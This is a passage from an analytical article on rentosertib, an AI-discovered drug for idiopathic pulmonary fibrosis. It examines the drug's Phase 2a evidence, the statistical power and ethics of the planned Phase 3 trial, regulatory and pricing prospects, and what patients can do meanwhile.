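A difference has to be about twice the standard error, or roughly 118 mL, to be statistically significant. Suppose a drug's true benefit is 50 mL. About one in eight trials of this size would reach the threshold, and those that did would report an average benefit of nearly 150 mL, three times the true figure. A large trial would then find 50 mL, which would seem disappointing. Rentosertib's reported advantage of 119 mL is right at the threshold, so it could easily exaggerate a smaller real effect.

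A short trial makes this worse. Spagnolo and Maher estimate that, when FVC is the main outcome, a three-month trial needs about twice as many patients as a year-long one.

Changes in FVC over three months still help predict how patients will fare. Spagnolo and Maher cite an analysis of 1,819 patients from 10 trials in which each 2.5% fall in FVC over that period was associated with a 15% higher risk of death. The link was similar in patients on treatment and on placebo. So if rentosertib really does raise FVC in the first 12 weeks, that would probably be a good sign, but as bexotegrast showed, a drug can improve FVC early on and still harm patients in other ways.

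### Other small trials with similar gains

Other current candidates have also had striking 12-week results. GRI-0621's advantage of 99 mL came from a trial of 35 patients. If FVC varied as much there as in GENESIS-IPF, the margin of error would be at least 120 mL, so that result too is compatible with no effect. In a 12-week trial of 41 patients, percent-predicted FVC rose by about 2 percentage points on taladegib, which blocks a growth signal called Hedgehog, and fell by about 1 point on placebo.

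Patients on ziritaxestat and nerandomilast also gained FVC on average over 12 weeks, and neither drug stopped the decline in Phase 3.

### A rough success rate

Four of the eight drugs in the table slowed the loss of FVC in a late-stage trial. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 16% to 84%. The count would be three of eight if admilparant's effect proves too small or inconsistent to matter, and four of nine if we added BMS-986020, which never reached Phase 3. We counted a drug as a success if it slowed the loss of FVC, whether or not it extended life.

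Rentosertib's chance of success is probably below half, because its early evidence is more like that of the drugs that failed. The three drugs whose Phase 2 trials had more than 120 patients all succeeded, at least provisionally. Of the five with smaller trials, only pirfenidone did. Rentosertib's trial, GENESIS-IPF, had 71 patients across four groups, and its result was not clearly different from chance. One in three is a reasonable guess, though one in five or one in two would also be defensible.

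This rate already reflects much of the risk of a new target such as TNIK, because most of the drugs in the table were also the first of their kind in IPF. Admilparant is an exception, since an earlier drug, BMS-986020, had acted on the same receptor and slowed the loss of FVC in patients. No earlier drug has provided that kind of support for TNIK. Even a tested pathway is an unreliable guide, however. Ziritaxestat, which reduces the production of LPA, failed, while admilparant, which blocks one of LPA's receptors, seems to work.

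The use of AI to find rentosertib is not a good reason to adjust the estimate. Insilico Medicine tested its target-finding software partly on whether it could predict which targets drug companies would pursue, and those companies also pursued autotaxin and connective tissue growth factor. Insilico's chemistry software helped produce a pill that reaches the lungs and blocks TNIK in the laboratory, but ziritaxestat was also a pill that hit its target. AI might still prove better than older methods at choosing targets that matter in patients, but too few drugs with AI-found targets have reached Phase 3 for anyone to know.

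## What can the Phase 3 trial show?

GENESIS-IPF-3 is large enough to show whether rentosertib slows the loss of FVC about as much as nintedanib did in its main trials. It has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a benefit the size of nerandomilast's, and it is too small to show whether rentosertib prolongs life.

### The design

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 people with IPF at 47 centres in China and give them either rentosertib or placebo tablets once a day for 52 weeks. Participants must be over 40 and have a reduced FVC, according to Proffitt. Zuojun Xu, who led the Phase 2a trial, is also leading this one.

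The primary outcome is the annual rate of decline in FVC, and the main secondary outcome is the time until a patient's disease first progresses. Insilico Medicine's Chinese announcement, *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (2026), also lists DLCO and a quality-of-life questionnaire.

A rate of decline is usually the slope of a line fitted to all of a patient's readings, so it can understate a benefit that comes early and then stops growing. Suppose rentosertib raised FVC by 100 mL in the first 12 weeks and patients then declined as fast as those on placebo. They would still be 100 mL ahead of the placebo group at the end of the year. But fitting straight lines to readings at the start and at weeks 12, 24, 36 and 52 would give a benefit of about 78 mL a year.

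The company's July announcements do not give the dose. It is probably 60 mg, the only once-daily dose that appeared to raise FVC in Phase 2a. Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that in China the company skipped Phase 2b, the stage in which researchers usually settle the dose. The trial has only one rentosertib group, so it depends on a dose chosen from data on about 18 patients per dose. In admilparant's Phase 3 trial, only the lower of two doses clearly worked, so a trial of the higher dose alone would have counted as a failure.

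### A year on placebo

It is also unclear whether participants may take pirfenidone or nintedanib during the trial, and the company's announcements do not mention a rule. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, calls the trial a monotherapy programme, which suggests that neither drug is allowed, but also compares its design to that of FIBRONEER-IPF, which allowed background therapy.

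Insilico Medicine would have scientific reasons to exclude patients taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. The gain in Phase 2a came mostly from patients who took neither drug, and four of the seven patients who stopped treatment because of liver problems were on nintedanib.

Patients on placebo, though, could come to considerable harm. Nintedanib reduced the loss of FVC by about 110 mL a year in its main trials, and patients rarely regain what they lose. If the difference in deaths between nintedanib and placebo in those trials was real, leaving 160 people untreated for a year would also lead to about four more deaths.

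The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, allows placebo in place of a proven treatment only if there are compelling scientific reasons and going without the treatment does not expose patients to additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. For a patient who would otherwise take an antifibrotic, a year without one is hard to reconcile with the second condition.

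Many people with IPF would not, however. Some cannot tolerate or afford the approved drugs, and others decline them. A placebo group of these patients is defensible, particularly if they can start an approved drug when they get worse, as they could in pamrevlumab's Phase 3 trial. A placebo group would be much harder to defend if doctors encouraged patients to stop or postpone nintedanib to qualify.

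Letting patients start another drug partway through would make the two groups more alike and a real effect harder to detect. The company could avoid this by testing rentosertib on top of existing treatment, or by giving the comparison group an approved drug, as SURPASS-IPF does, though that trial needs 1,100 patients.

Proffitt reports that participants who want to stay on rentosertib after the 52 weeks can join an extension in which everyone knows they are taking the drug. This may make the trial more attractive, but it does not make up for a year without a proven treatment.

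### How small a benefit could the trial detect?

The answer depends mainly on the number of patients and on how much their FVC changes vary. The announcements do not give the randomisation ratio, so this calculation assumes two equal groups of 160. It also assumes no missing data and a standard deviation of 270 to 300 mL. Nerandomilast's Phase 3 trial implies about 275 mL, and ziritaxestat's trials imply about 315 mL. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then:

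270 × √(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 30 mL

With a standard deviation of 300 mL, the standard error is about 34 mL. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 85 to 94 mL. If the company assigned two patients to rentosertib for every one to placebo, the range would rise to about 90 to 100 mL.

| True benefit over a year | Comparable to | Chance of a significant result (SD 270 mL) | Chance of a significant result (SD 300 mL) |
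|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mL | A modest effect | 38% | 32% |
| 69 mL | Nerandomilast | 63% | 54% |
| 97 mL | The company's Phase 2a estimate for 60 mg | 89% | 82% |
| 110 mL | Nintedanib | 95% | 91% |

GENESIS-IPF-3 is about the right size if the Phase 2a estimate is accurate and the benefit lasts a year. But small trials tend to produce inflated estimates, and the true effect could easily be half as large. FIBRONEER-IPF, with about 390 patients per group, had a better than 90% chance of detecting a 69 mL benefit. GENESIS-IPF-3 would need about 270 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size.

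Other companies are planning larger trials. Decentrialz's *A Adaptive Design Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety* lists 508 patients for a placebo-controlled Phase 3 trial of TDI01 in China, and Syfrah (2026) lists 420 for a Phase 3 trial of HSK44459.

These estimates may also be optimistic. Pamrevlumab's Phase 3 trial had 356 patients, slightly more than GENESIS-IPF-3, yet its margin of error was about 125 mL, twice what the formula above gives. Missing readings, and the method used to fill them in, may explain some of the gap. If GENESIS-IPF-3 is equally imprecise, rentosertib would have to beat placebo by about 130 mL for the result to be significant.

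Dropouts are a particular concern because a third of the patients on 60 mg a day left the Phase 2a trial within 12 weeks. At the same rate, more than 50 of the 160 patients on rentosertib would leave the Phase 3 trial in the first three months. Researchers can use the readings from patients who leave early to help estimate the rate of decline, but they can only guess at those patients' later decline unless they keep measuring them after they stop the pills.

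Differences in how staff coach patients through the breathing tests could also add a lot of noise, because each centre will enrol about seven patients on average. In the company's announcement, Xu asked for attention to "cross-center data consistency".

### What a positive result would mean

Rentosertib would need a measured advantage of roughly 60 to 65 mL to reach statistical significance, which would be good evidence that it works. If there is a one in three chance that rentosertib has a useful effect, and the trial has a 70% chance of detecting that effect, a significant benefit would raise the probability that the drug works to about 93%.

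The size of the effect would remain uncertain. A measured advantage of 90 mL would have a confidence interval of about 30 to 150 mL, so rentosertib could be much weaker than nerandomilast or stronger than nintedanib. A significant result would probably still overstate the benefit somewhat. If the true benefit were 50 mL, trials of this size that reached significance would measure an average benefit of about 84 mL.

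The average change in the rentosertib group would also matter, because the Phase 2a trial raised hopes that the drug could stop or reverse the decline. With 160 patients, the margin of error for that average would be about 44 mL. If patients on rentosertib lost 20 mL over the year and those on placebo lost 200 mL, rentosertib would have come much closer to stopping the average decline than any approved drug did in its main trials. If they lost 110 mL, rentosertib would have slowed the disease, as approved drugs already do.

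Better results than placebo would not show that rentosertib is better than an approved drug, because the trial does not assign any group to one. If the trial excludes background therapy, it could not show whether rentosertib helps patients who already take nintedanib or pirfenidone. It would also miss any harmful interaction with those drugs, as ziritaxestat's early trial did.

### Null and ambiguous results

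If the two groups declined at the same rate, the confidence interval would run from about −62 to 62 mL. This would rule out a benefit as large as nintedanib's and make one as large as nerandomilast's unlikely. Under the same assumptions, a non-significant result would lower the probability that rentosertib works from one in three to about 13%. The company would then have little reason to continue with this dose in IPF, though the result would be weaker evidence against other doses or other drugs that block TNIK.

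A measured advantage of 50 mL would be much harder to interpret, because the interval would be about −12 to 112 mL, which includes both no effect and the full effect of nintedanib. This is roughly what happened with pamrevlumab, whose developer had also planned for a larger benefit. Pirfenidone recovered from a similar setback only because its maker ran another large trial.

The result could also be ambiguous if FVC improved while other outcomes got worse. Bexotegrast had an advantage in FVC even while patients taking it had more exacerbations and hospital stays. If rentosertib showed the same pattern, a significant FVC result should not be enough to recommend it.

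### Disease progression, deaths and side effects

The trial has little power to detect an effect on disease progression events. The announcement does not define these, but similar trials have counted deaths, hospital admissions for breathing problems and large falls in FVC. If 30% of the placebo group had such an event within a year, rentosertib would have to nearly halve the rate to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Treprostinil cut the rate by about 30% in trials nearly twice as large. Even a clear result might come mostly from the falls in FVC, and so add little to what the primary outcome shows.

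Even fewer patients will die. At the placebo death rate in nintedanib's trials, about 12 or 13 of the 160 patients on placebo would die within a year. If rentosertib reduced the death rate by 30%, about 9 would die on the drug, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio would run from about 0.3 to 1.6. A one-year trial would need nearly 3,700 patients to detect that reduction reliably. Following patients into the extension will not solve this problem, because those who were on placebo can then take rentosertib.

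The trial will be more informative about common side effects. PUMCH reports that liver abnormalities and diarrhoea each affected 14.8% of patients in Phase 2a, which matches 8 of the 54 people on rentosertib. At that rate, about 24 of the 160 patients on rentosertib in Phase 3 would have liver abnormalities, enough for a useful comparison with placebo. The longer treatment could also show whether these abnormalities become more common.

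The company's announcements do not describe the liver safeguards. A careful protocol would exclude people with existing liver disease and require blood tests and stopping rules at least as strict as those for nintedanib. An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial, as the board for the bexotegrast trial did. Rare harms may still go unnoticed. If rentosertib caused liver failure in one patient in 200 over the year, the chance of seeing at least one case among 160 people would be about 55%.

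Insilico Medicine is also developing an inhaled version that might spare the liver by delivering more of the drug to the lungs and less to the rest of the body. The company applied in January 2026 to begin a Phase 1 trial of it in China, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Success with the tablets would support the choice of target, but the inhaled drug would need its own trials.

Proffitt reports that researchers will also measure proteins in participants' blood. The trial will follow 320 patients for a year, so researchers could check whether an early fall in COL1A1 predicts slower loss of FVC later, which the 12-week trial could not establish. Zhavoronkov hopes the data will help identify other diseases that rentosertib might treat.

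### Patients outside China

If rentosertib works in China, it will probably work elsewhere, because the scarring process should be much the same. But the size of the benefit could differ, because background treatment, other illnesses and the speed of decline vary between countries. In FIBRONEER-IPF, for example, American patients on placebo lost considerably more FVC than the placebo group as a whole.

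The US Phase 2a trial was meant to provide some evidence on this, but it has recruited slowly. It began in February 2024 with a target of 60 patients. By November 2025 the company had cut the target to 40 and was still recruiting, according to Decentrialz's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. By comparison, the Chinese trial enrolled 71 patients in nine months. FDAAA TrialsTracker still listed the US trial as ongoing in late March 2026, a month after its planned completion date.

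The revised trial compares rentosertib with placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. With about 20 patients in each group, its margin of error for FVC would be more than 110 mL, so it could not confirm the Chinese result. It could show whether the same liver problems and diarrhoea occur in American patients.

Plans for a larger US trial seem to have stalled. In 2025 Scrip reported that Insilico Medicine intended to run a combined Phase 2b and Phase 3 trial there. But the company's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) discloses that it has placed its FDA application for oral rentosertib on inactive status because of "changes in our R&D strategies". A company needs an active application of this kind to test an experimental drug on people in the United States, so the US Phase 2a trial has presumably finished or stopped early.

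The change does not appear in the same notes in the 2025 annual report, so the company probably made it in 2026. This was the company's own decision, unlike a clinical hold, which the FDA imposes when it has concerns about a trial. The company can ask to resume testing later, and it may be waiting for the Chinese results or for a partner to share the cost. It did not mention a Phase 3 trial outside China in its July announcement.

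### When the results will come

Insilico Medicine expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and report the first results in December 2029, according to Proffitt. It hopes to apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it that September.

The schedule allows 26 months to recruit 320 patients, or about 12 a month. If each centre enrolled patients as quickly as in the Chinese Phase 2a trial, 47 centres would need about 19 months. But about half of the Phase 2a participants were on another antifibrotic. If GENESIS-IPF-3 excludes such patients and centres otherwise recruit at the same pace, recruitment could take more than three years. The trial of TDI01 will also be competing for some of the same patients.

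The last patient will finish treatment in about November 2029, which leaves only a month to check and analyse the data before the first results are due. Even if the company meets every date, approval would come nearly 11 years after it chose TNIK as a target. Zhavoronkov told reporters that AI speeds up the work until a company has a drug candidate, but that after that the company moves at the same pace as others.

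## What would success mean for patients?

If rentosertib works about as well as today's drugs, a typical patient would take perhaps a year and a half longer to lose another half-litre of lung capacity. A drug that nearly stopped the decline would help far more, but no approved IPF drug has done that in a Phase 3 trial. Patients in China could get rentosertib in late 2030 at the earliest, and patients elsewhere would probably wait several years longer.

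### From millilitres to years

In nerandomilast's Phase 3 trial, FIBRONEER-IPF, average FVC fell by 184 mL in a year on placebo and 115 mL on the higher dose. If those rates stayed constant, the time to lose 500 mL would be:

Placebo: 500 ÷ 184 ≈ 2.7 years

Nerandomilast: 500 ÷ 115 ≈ 4.3 years

A loss of 500 mL would take the trial's average participant from 78% of predicted FVC to about 64%, and nerandomilast would delay that loss by about 1.6 years. The table shows the same calculation for rentosertib. "Near-halt" means a loss of 30 mL a year, roughly what a healthy older adult loses.

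| Possible result | Change in FVC | Time to lose 500 mL |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | −184 mL a year | 2.7 years |
| Slowing, as on nerandomilast | −115 mL a year | 4.3 years |
| Near-halt | −30 mL a year | About 17 years |
| Lasting gain | +100 mL in 12 weeks, then −30 mL a year | About 20 years |
| Brief gain | +100 mL in 12 weeks, then −184 mL a year | 3.5 years |

If a drug nearly halted the decline in FVC, most 70-year-olds would probably die of something else before they lost 500 mL. Inhaled treprostinil has come closest to nearly halting the decline, though many patients stopped taking it. A lasting gain in FVC would also keep patients above their starting level for more than three years.

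The Phase 2a trial could not distinguish a lasting gain from a brief one, and even a one-year trial might make a brief gain look better. After a year, a patient with a brief gain would have lost only about 42 mL, compared with 115 mL for a patient on a drug that steadily slows the decline. The patient on the steady drug would be better off only after about two years. In the Phase 3 results, it will therefore matter whether the gap between rentosertib and placebo is still growing in the second half of the year.

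Constant loss is a simplification. Some patients stay stable for long periods, others lose a lot in a single acute exacerbation, and many die before they lose 500 mL. A patient who takes 1.6 years longer to lose 500 mL will not necessarily live 1.6 years longer.

FVC is linked even more weakly to how people feel. *Changes in Lung Function and Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Todd, Neely and colleagues, 2025) covers 736 people in a patient registry who rated how far breathlessness limited their activities. Over the first year, FVC fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points of the predicted value in people who became clearly more limited, and by 1.2 points in those who became clearly less limited. Changes in FVC explained only about 8% of the variation in changes in the activity score, and no cut-off for FVC loss reliably identified patients who felt worse. Noise in both measures weakens any correlation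 between them, but results for nerandomilast also suggest a weak link, because the drug slowed FVC loss without clearly improving symptoms.

### What patients ask for

In September 2014 the FDA held a public meeting with about 60 patients and patient representatives. According to the FDA's *The Voice of the Patient* (2015), nearly all named breathlessness among their worst symptoms, more than three-quarters named cough and more than half named fatigue. One participant said getting dressed was a struggle that took an hour and a half. Others had given up hobbies, retired early or moved to a home without stairs. Many depended on oxygen but hated it, and one compared needing it to "being in jail". Short of a cure, they hoped for a drug that would slow the disease, ease the symptoms and improve their quality of life.

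The meeting took place less than three weeks before the FDA approved nintedanib and pirfenidone, so few of the participants had experienced the side effects of either. Patients who have lived with these drugs seem to give side effects more weight. In *I-PreFer Study*, Hollmen, Wijsenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked 95 patients in six European countries to choose between pairs of imaginary drugs with different benefits and side effects. The odds that a patient would choose a drug were 3.9 times as high if it caused no nausea rather than severe nausea, 3 times as high if it extended life by more than a year rather than not at all, and about twice as high if it slowed the disease. Lung specialists who made similar choices gave the most weight to lung function and exacerbations.

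The result depends on the options offered, and severe nausea is much worse than mild nausea, so the result does not mean that patients would rather avoid nausea than live longer. Two smaller surveys, of 33 and 35 patients, found that people cared more about lung function than about stomach and bowel problems. In the European study, patients aged 70 or under cared more about survival and reversing the disease than older patients did.

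Side effects are common. *Patient-reported experiences of pulmonary fibrosis in the UK* (Massen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 survey by a UK charity in which 91% of respondents who had taken an antifibrotic reported side effects. Diarrhoea affected 58%, and about half had nausea or a poor appetite. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the survey also covered other forms of lung scarring.

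Patients in China, where rentosertib would first go on sale, have similar complaints. Those interviewed for *Patient experiences of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) in China* (2026) were troubled most by cough and breathlessness, and also described effects on their sleep, social life and finances.

A positive Phase 3 trial would show that rentosertib slows the loss of FVC over a year and give a reasonable picture of common side effects. However, the trial is too small to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

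Rentosertib might also relieve breathlessness and fatigue, but the trial may not show it. The trial includes a quality-of-life questionnaire, but 320 patients are too few to reveal an effect on symptoms unless it is considerably larger than nerandomilast's. Cough is perhaps the symptom most likely to improve, because it seemed to do so in Phase 2a, but Insilico Medicine's announcement of the trial does not mention a cough measure.

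John Griffin, a doctor who writes about new treatments, similarly argues in *The Arising* (2026) that the gain in FVC in the Phase 2a trial does not show that patients regained the everyday abilities they most wanted back. He also notes that all three patients on 60 mg once a day who had an acute exacerbation needed hospital treatment, while the one placebo patient who had an exacerbation did not. The numbers are too small to blame the drug, but a patient who had to stay in hospital would hardly call the year a success, even with a better FVC.

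### Why existing scar may remain

Chang Chen, a lead investigator of the Phase 3 trial, said in the company's July announcement that rentosertib had shown potential to "control and even reverse the progression of IPF". Patients could easily take that to mean their lungs would heal.

But as Tian and colleagues point out, making fibroblasts less active does not remove the scar they have already made. By the time a patient is diagnosed, collagen has often replaced or distorted many of the air sacs, and chemical links between the collagen fibres make the tissue stiff and hard to break down. Even if a drug stops fibroblasts from adding to the scar, the body would still have to clear it and rebuild the thin walls through which oxygen passes.

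The fibroblasts may also be slow to change. Tian and colleagues describe lasting changes in how the cells package their DNA and use energy, which may keep them active after the original injury is gone. No study has followed these cells in patients long enough to show that the active state is permanent, so it may be reversible.

FVC could still rise without any loss of scar. Myofibroblasts pull on the tissue around them, and if a drug made them relax, the lung might stretch a little further. Less inflammation could also raise FVC. Tian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reversal by whether collagen production, tissue mechanics and lung function stay better after treatment stops. As far as the company has described it, the Phase 3 trial does not include such a test.

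A drug that halts IPF would therefore do most for people who start it early. Someone who begins treatment at 80% of predicted FVC might stay near 80%, while someone who begins at 50% might stay near 50% and still need oxygen. Patients diagnosed late would miss much of the benefit. In the UK survey, about a quarter of patients had symptoms for at least a year before they told a health professional, and nearly a third of respondents with IPF reported an earlier misdiagnosis. At the rate of decline in the FIBRONEER-IPF placebo group, a patient would lose 184 mL of FVC with each year of delay and would probably not regain it.

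In 2022, UK patients, carers and clinicians ranked faster and more accurate diagnosis as the top priority for future research and new drugs to slow, halt or reverse the disease as the second, according to *Research priorities for progressive pulmonary fibrosis in the UK*.

### Where rentosertib would fit

Doctors could use rentosertib as a first treatment, as a replacement for a drug that a patient can't tolerate, or alongside another antifibrotic.

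The Phase 3 trial would most strongly support using rentosertib as a first treatment, particularly if it excludes people who take other antifibrotics. But newly diagnosed patients already have three approved drugs to choose from. If rentosertib slowed the decline in lung function about as much as nintedanib does, most doctors would have little reason to start with it unless it proved easier to take. They would have good reason to start with it if it nearly stopped the decline, even without a direct comparison between the two drugs.

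A more realistic role for a drug with a moderate benefit is to replace an existing antifibrotic. *Impact of Tiered Service Delivery Model on Antifibrotic Adherence and Outcomes* describes 89 patients with scarring lung diseases who stopped nintedanib or pirfenidone on their own because of side effects. The most common reasons were diarrhoea (39 patients), nausea or vomiting (33) and loss of appetite (33), and most patients had more than one. Patients on nintedanib were more likely to find diarrhoea intolerable, while those on pirfenidone were more likely to report intolerable lethargy, dizziness or loss of appetite.

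Like nintedanib, rentosertib causes diarrhoea and liver problems, so someone who stopped nintedanib for either reason might have the same problem again. Rentosertib could be a better choice for someone who became tired and lost their appetite on pirfenidone. Nerandomilast, which is fairly easy to tolerate when taken on its own, already meets part of the need for an alternative.

Adding rentosertib to another antifibrotic could help the most people, because many patients keep getting worse on current drugs. But this use has the least support. The Phase 2a trial, GENESIS-IPF, showed no clear benefit from combining the drugs and raised concern about liver problems with nintedanib. Doctors would want a trial of the combination, with frequent liver tests, before prescribing it widely. Nerandomilast or inhaled treprostinil might be safer to combine with rentosertib, but GENESIS-IPF did not test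 either.

### Approval in China and elsewhere

Insilico Medicine's schedule allows six months for approval in China, from March to September 2030. That roughly fits a priority review, which gives regulators 130 working days. A standard review gives them 200, which would delay approval until late 2030 or 2031. Any questions from the regulator would add more time.

Approval alone would not make the drug affordable. China's public insurance covers medicines on a national list, which the government updates each year after negotiating prices. In recent rounds, only drugs approved by the end of June could join that year's negotiations. If that rule still holds, a drug approved in September 2030 would have to wait for the 2031 round, and coverage would begin around January 2032. Companies have typically cut their prices by about 60% to get on the list.

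Trial participants could also face a gap. Under the plan Proffitt describes, they can stay on rentosertib in an extension that runs only until the company applies for approval. Unless the company prolongs it, they might have to stop taking the drug for at least six months while the regulator decides.

The FDA can approve a drug on foreign data alone if the results apply to American patients and medical practice, competent investigators ran the trials, and the agency can check the data, by inspection if necessary. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial took place only in China, after its advisers voted 14 to 1 to require another trial first. One objection was that the comparison group received a treatment that US doctors no longer considered standard. Rentosertib could face the same objection if patients on placebo in the Phase 3 trial go without an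 antifibrotic.

The agency has been more flexible when patients had no alternative. In 2023 it approved toripalimab for a rare cancer of the upper throat that had no approved drug, based on trials in Asia. IPF already has three approved drugs. The agency approved nerandomilast for IPF after a single Phase 3 trial in the disease, but that trial covered 36 countries.

European regulators also consider whether differences in genetics, other illnesses or usual treatment could change a drug's effect, and may request a smaller "bridging" study in European patients. They require trials run elsewhere to meet ethical standards equivalent to their own, so the company would have to justify giving patients a placebo for a year.

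According to PUMCH, rentosertib has held the FDA's orphan drug designation since February 2023. The designation brings tax credits, lower fees and seven years of market protection after approval, but does not lower the standard of evidence. The company would also need to reactivate its US application to test the oral drug. If it waited for the Chinese results and then ran an international trial at the speed it plans for the Chinese one, approval in the United States or Europe would come in about 2034. Approval could come earlier if a partner started the international trial before the Chinese results were in. A weak Chinese result would probably end the chance of approval in either market.

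### Prices and generic competition

Nintedanib has been expensive. 340B Report notes that Medicare has negotiated a price of $6,350 for a 30-day supply of Ofev, the original brand. That is about $77,000 a year, roughly half the 2024 list price. The new price takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*.

Cheaper generic versions of nintedanib (Ofev) are now arriving. Horak reports in *New generic of Ofev for IPF approved by FDA* that the Indian company Cipla planned to launch its version immediately after approval. Dexcel Pharma USA announces another in *Nintedanib Capsules Approval and Launch*. Pirfenidone has had generic competition in the United States since 2022. Prices usually fall sharply once several manufacturers compete, although patients and insurers may not see the full effect for a year or two.

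By the time rentosertib reaches the market, nintedanib and pirfenidone will probably be available as cheap generics in many countries. That would be good for patients whatever happens to rentosertib, and could make combination treatment more affordable. But insurers will want evidence that rentosertib offers something the generics don't, and a placebo-controlled trial cannot show that it beats them. In the United States, insurers may require patients to try one of the generics first, which would again make rentosertib a replacement rather than a first treatment.

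How much American patients pay for a drug depends on their type of coverage as well as the drug's price. Medicare Part D covers the antifibrotic pills and capped patients' yearly costs at $2,100 in 2026. McCrear explains that Part B covers inhaled treprostinil because patients take it with a medical device. Under Part B, patients pay 20% of the approved amount after a deductible, with no yearly limit in traditional Medicare unless they have extra insurance. As a pill, rentosertib would normally come under Part D.

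### What patients can do now

Delaying treatment to wait for rentosertib would be a poor plan. Even on the company's schedule, approval in China is nearly four years away, and a typical patient survives about that long after diagnosis. Nintedanib slows the loss of forced vital capacity by about 110 mL a year. If that benefit continued, a patient who went without the drug until September 2030 would lose about 400 mL more than a treated patient, probably permanently.

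Patients who are not on an antifibrotic can ask a specialist whether one would suit them. Those who stopped one because of side effects may do better on a lower dose, with medicine for diarrhoea, or on a different drug, such as nerandomilast. An early assessment is important for people who might qualify for a lung transplant, because age and frailty can make them ineligible later.

Some of the most useful help for patients is non-drug care. Patients at the FDA meeting said that pulmonary rehabilitation, a programme of supervised exercise and education, increased their stamina and put them in touch with others who had the same illness. Oxygen can make it easier to stay active, although the equipment is a burden. In the UK survey, however, 38% of respondents said they could not get oxygen services that they thought would help, and 41% said the same of psychological support.

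Clinical trials are another option. GENESIS-IPF-3 is recruiting people over 40 in China. Trials under way or planned elsewhere include SURPASS-IPF, in which every participant gets an active drug, either deupirfenidone or pirfenidone. AJMC reported in November 2026 on RENEW, a placebo-controlled trial of the inhaled drug LTI-03. Before joining a trial, patients should ask whether they can keep taking their current antifibrotic, what happens if they get worse, and whether they can get the trial drug afterwards. If they would have to stop a treatment that is helping, they should discuss with their own doctor how much lung function they might lose.
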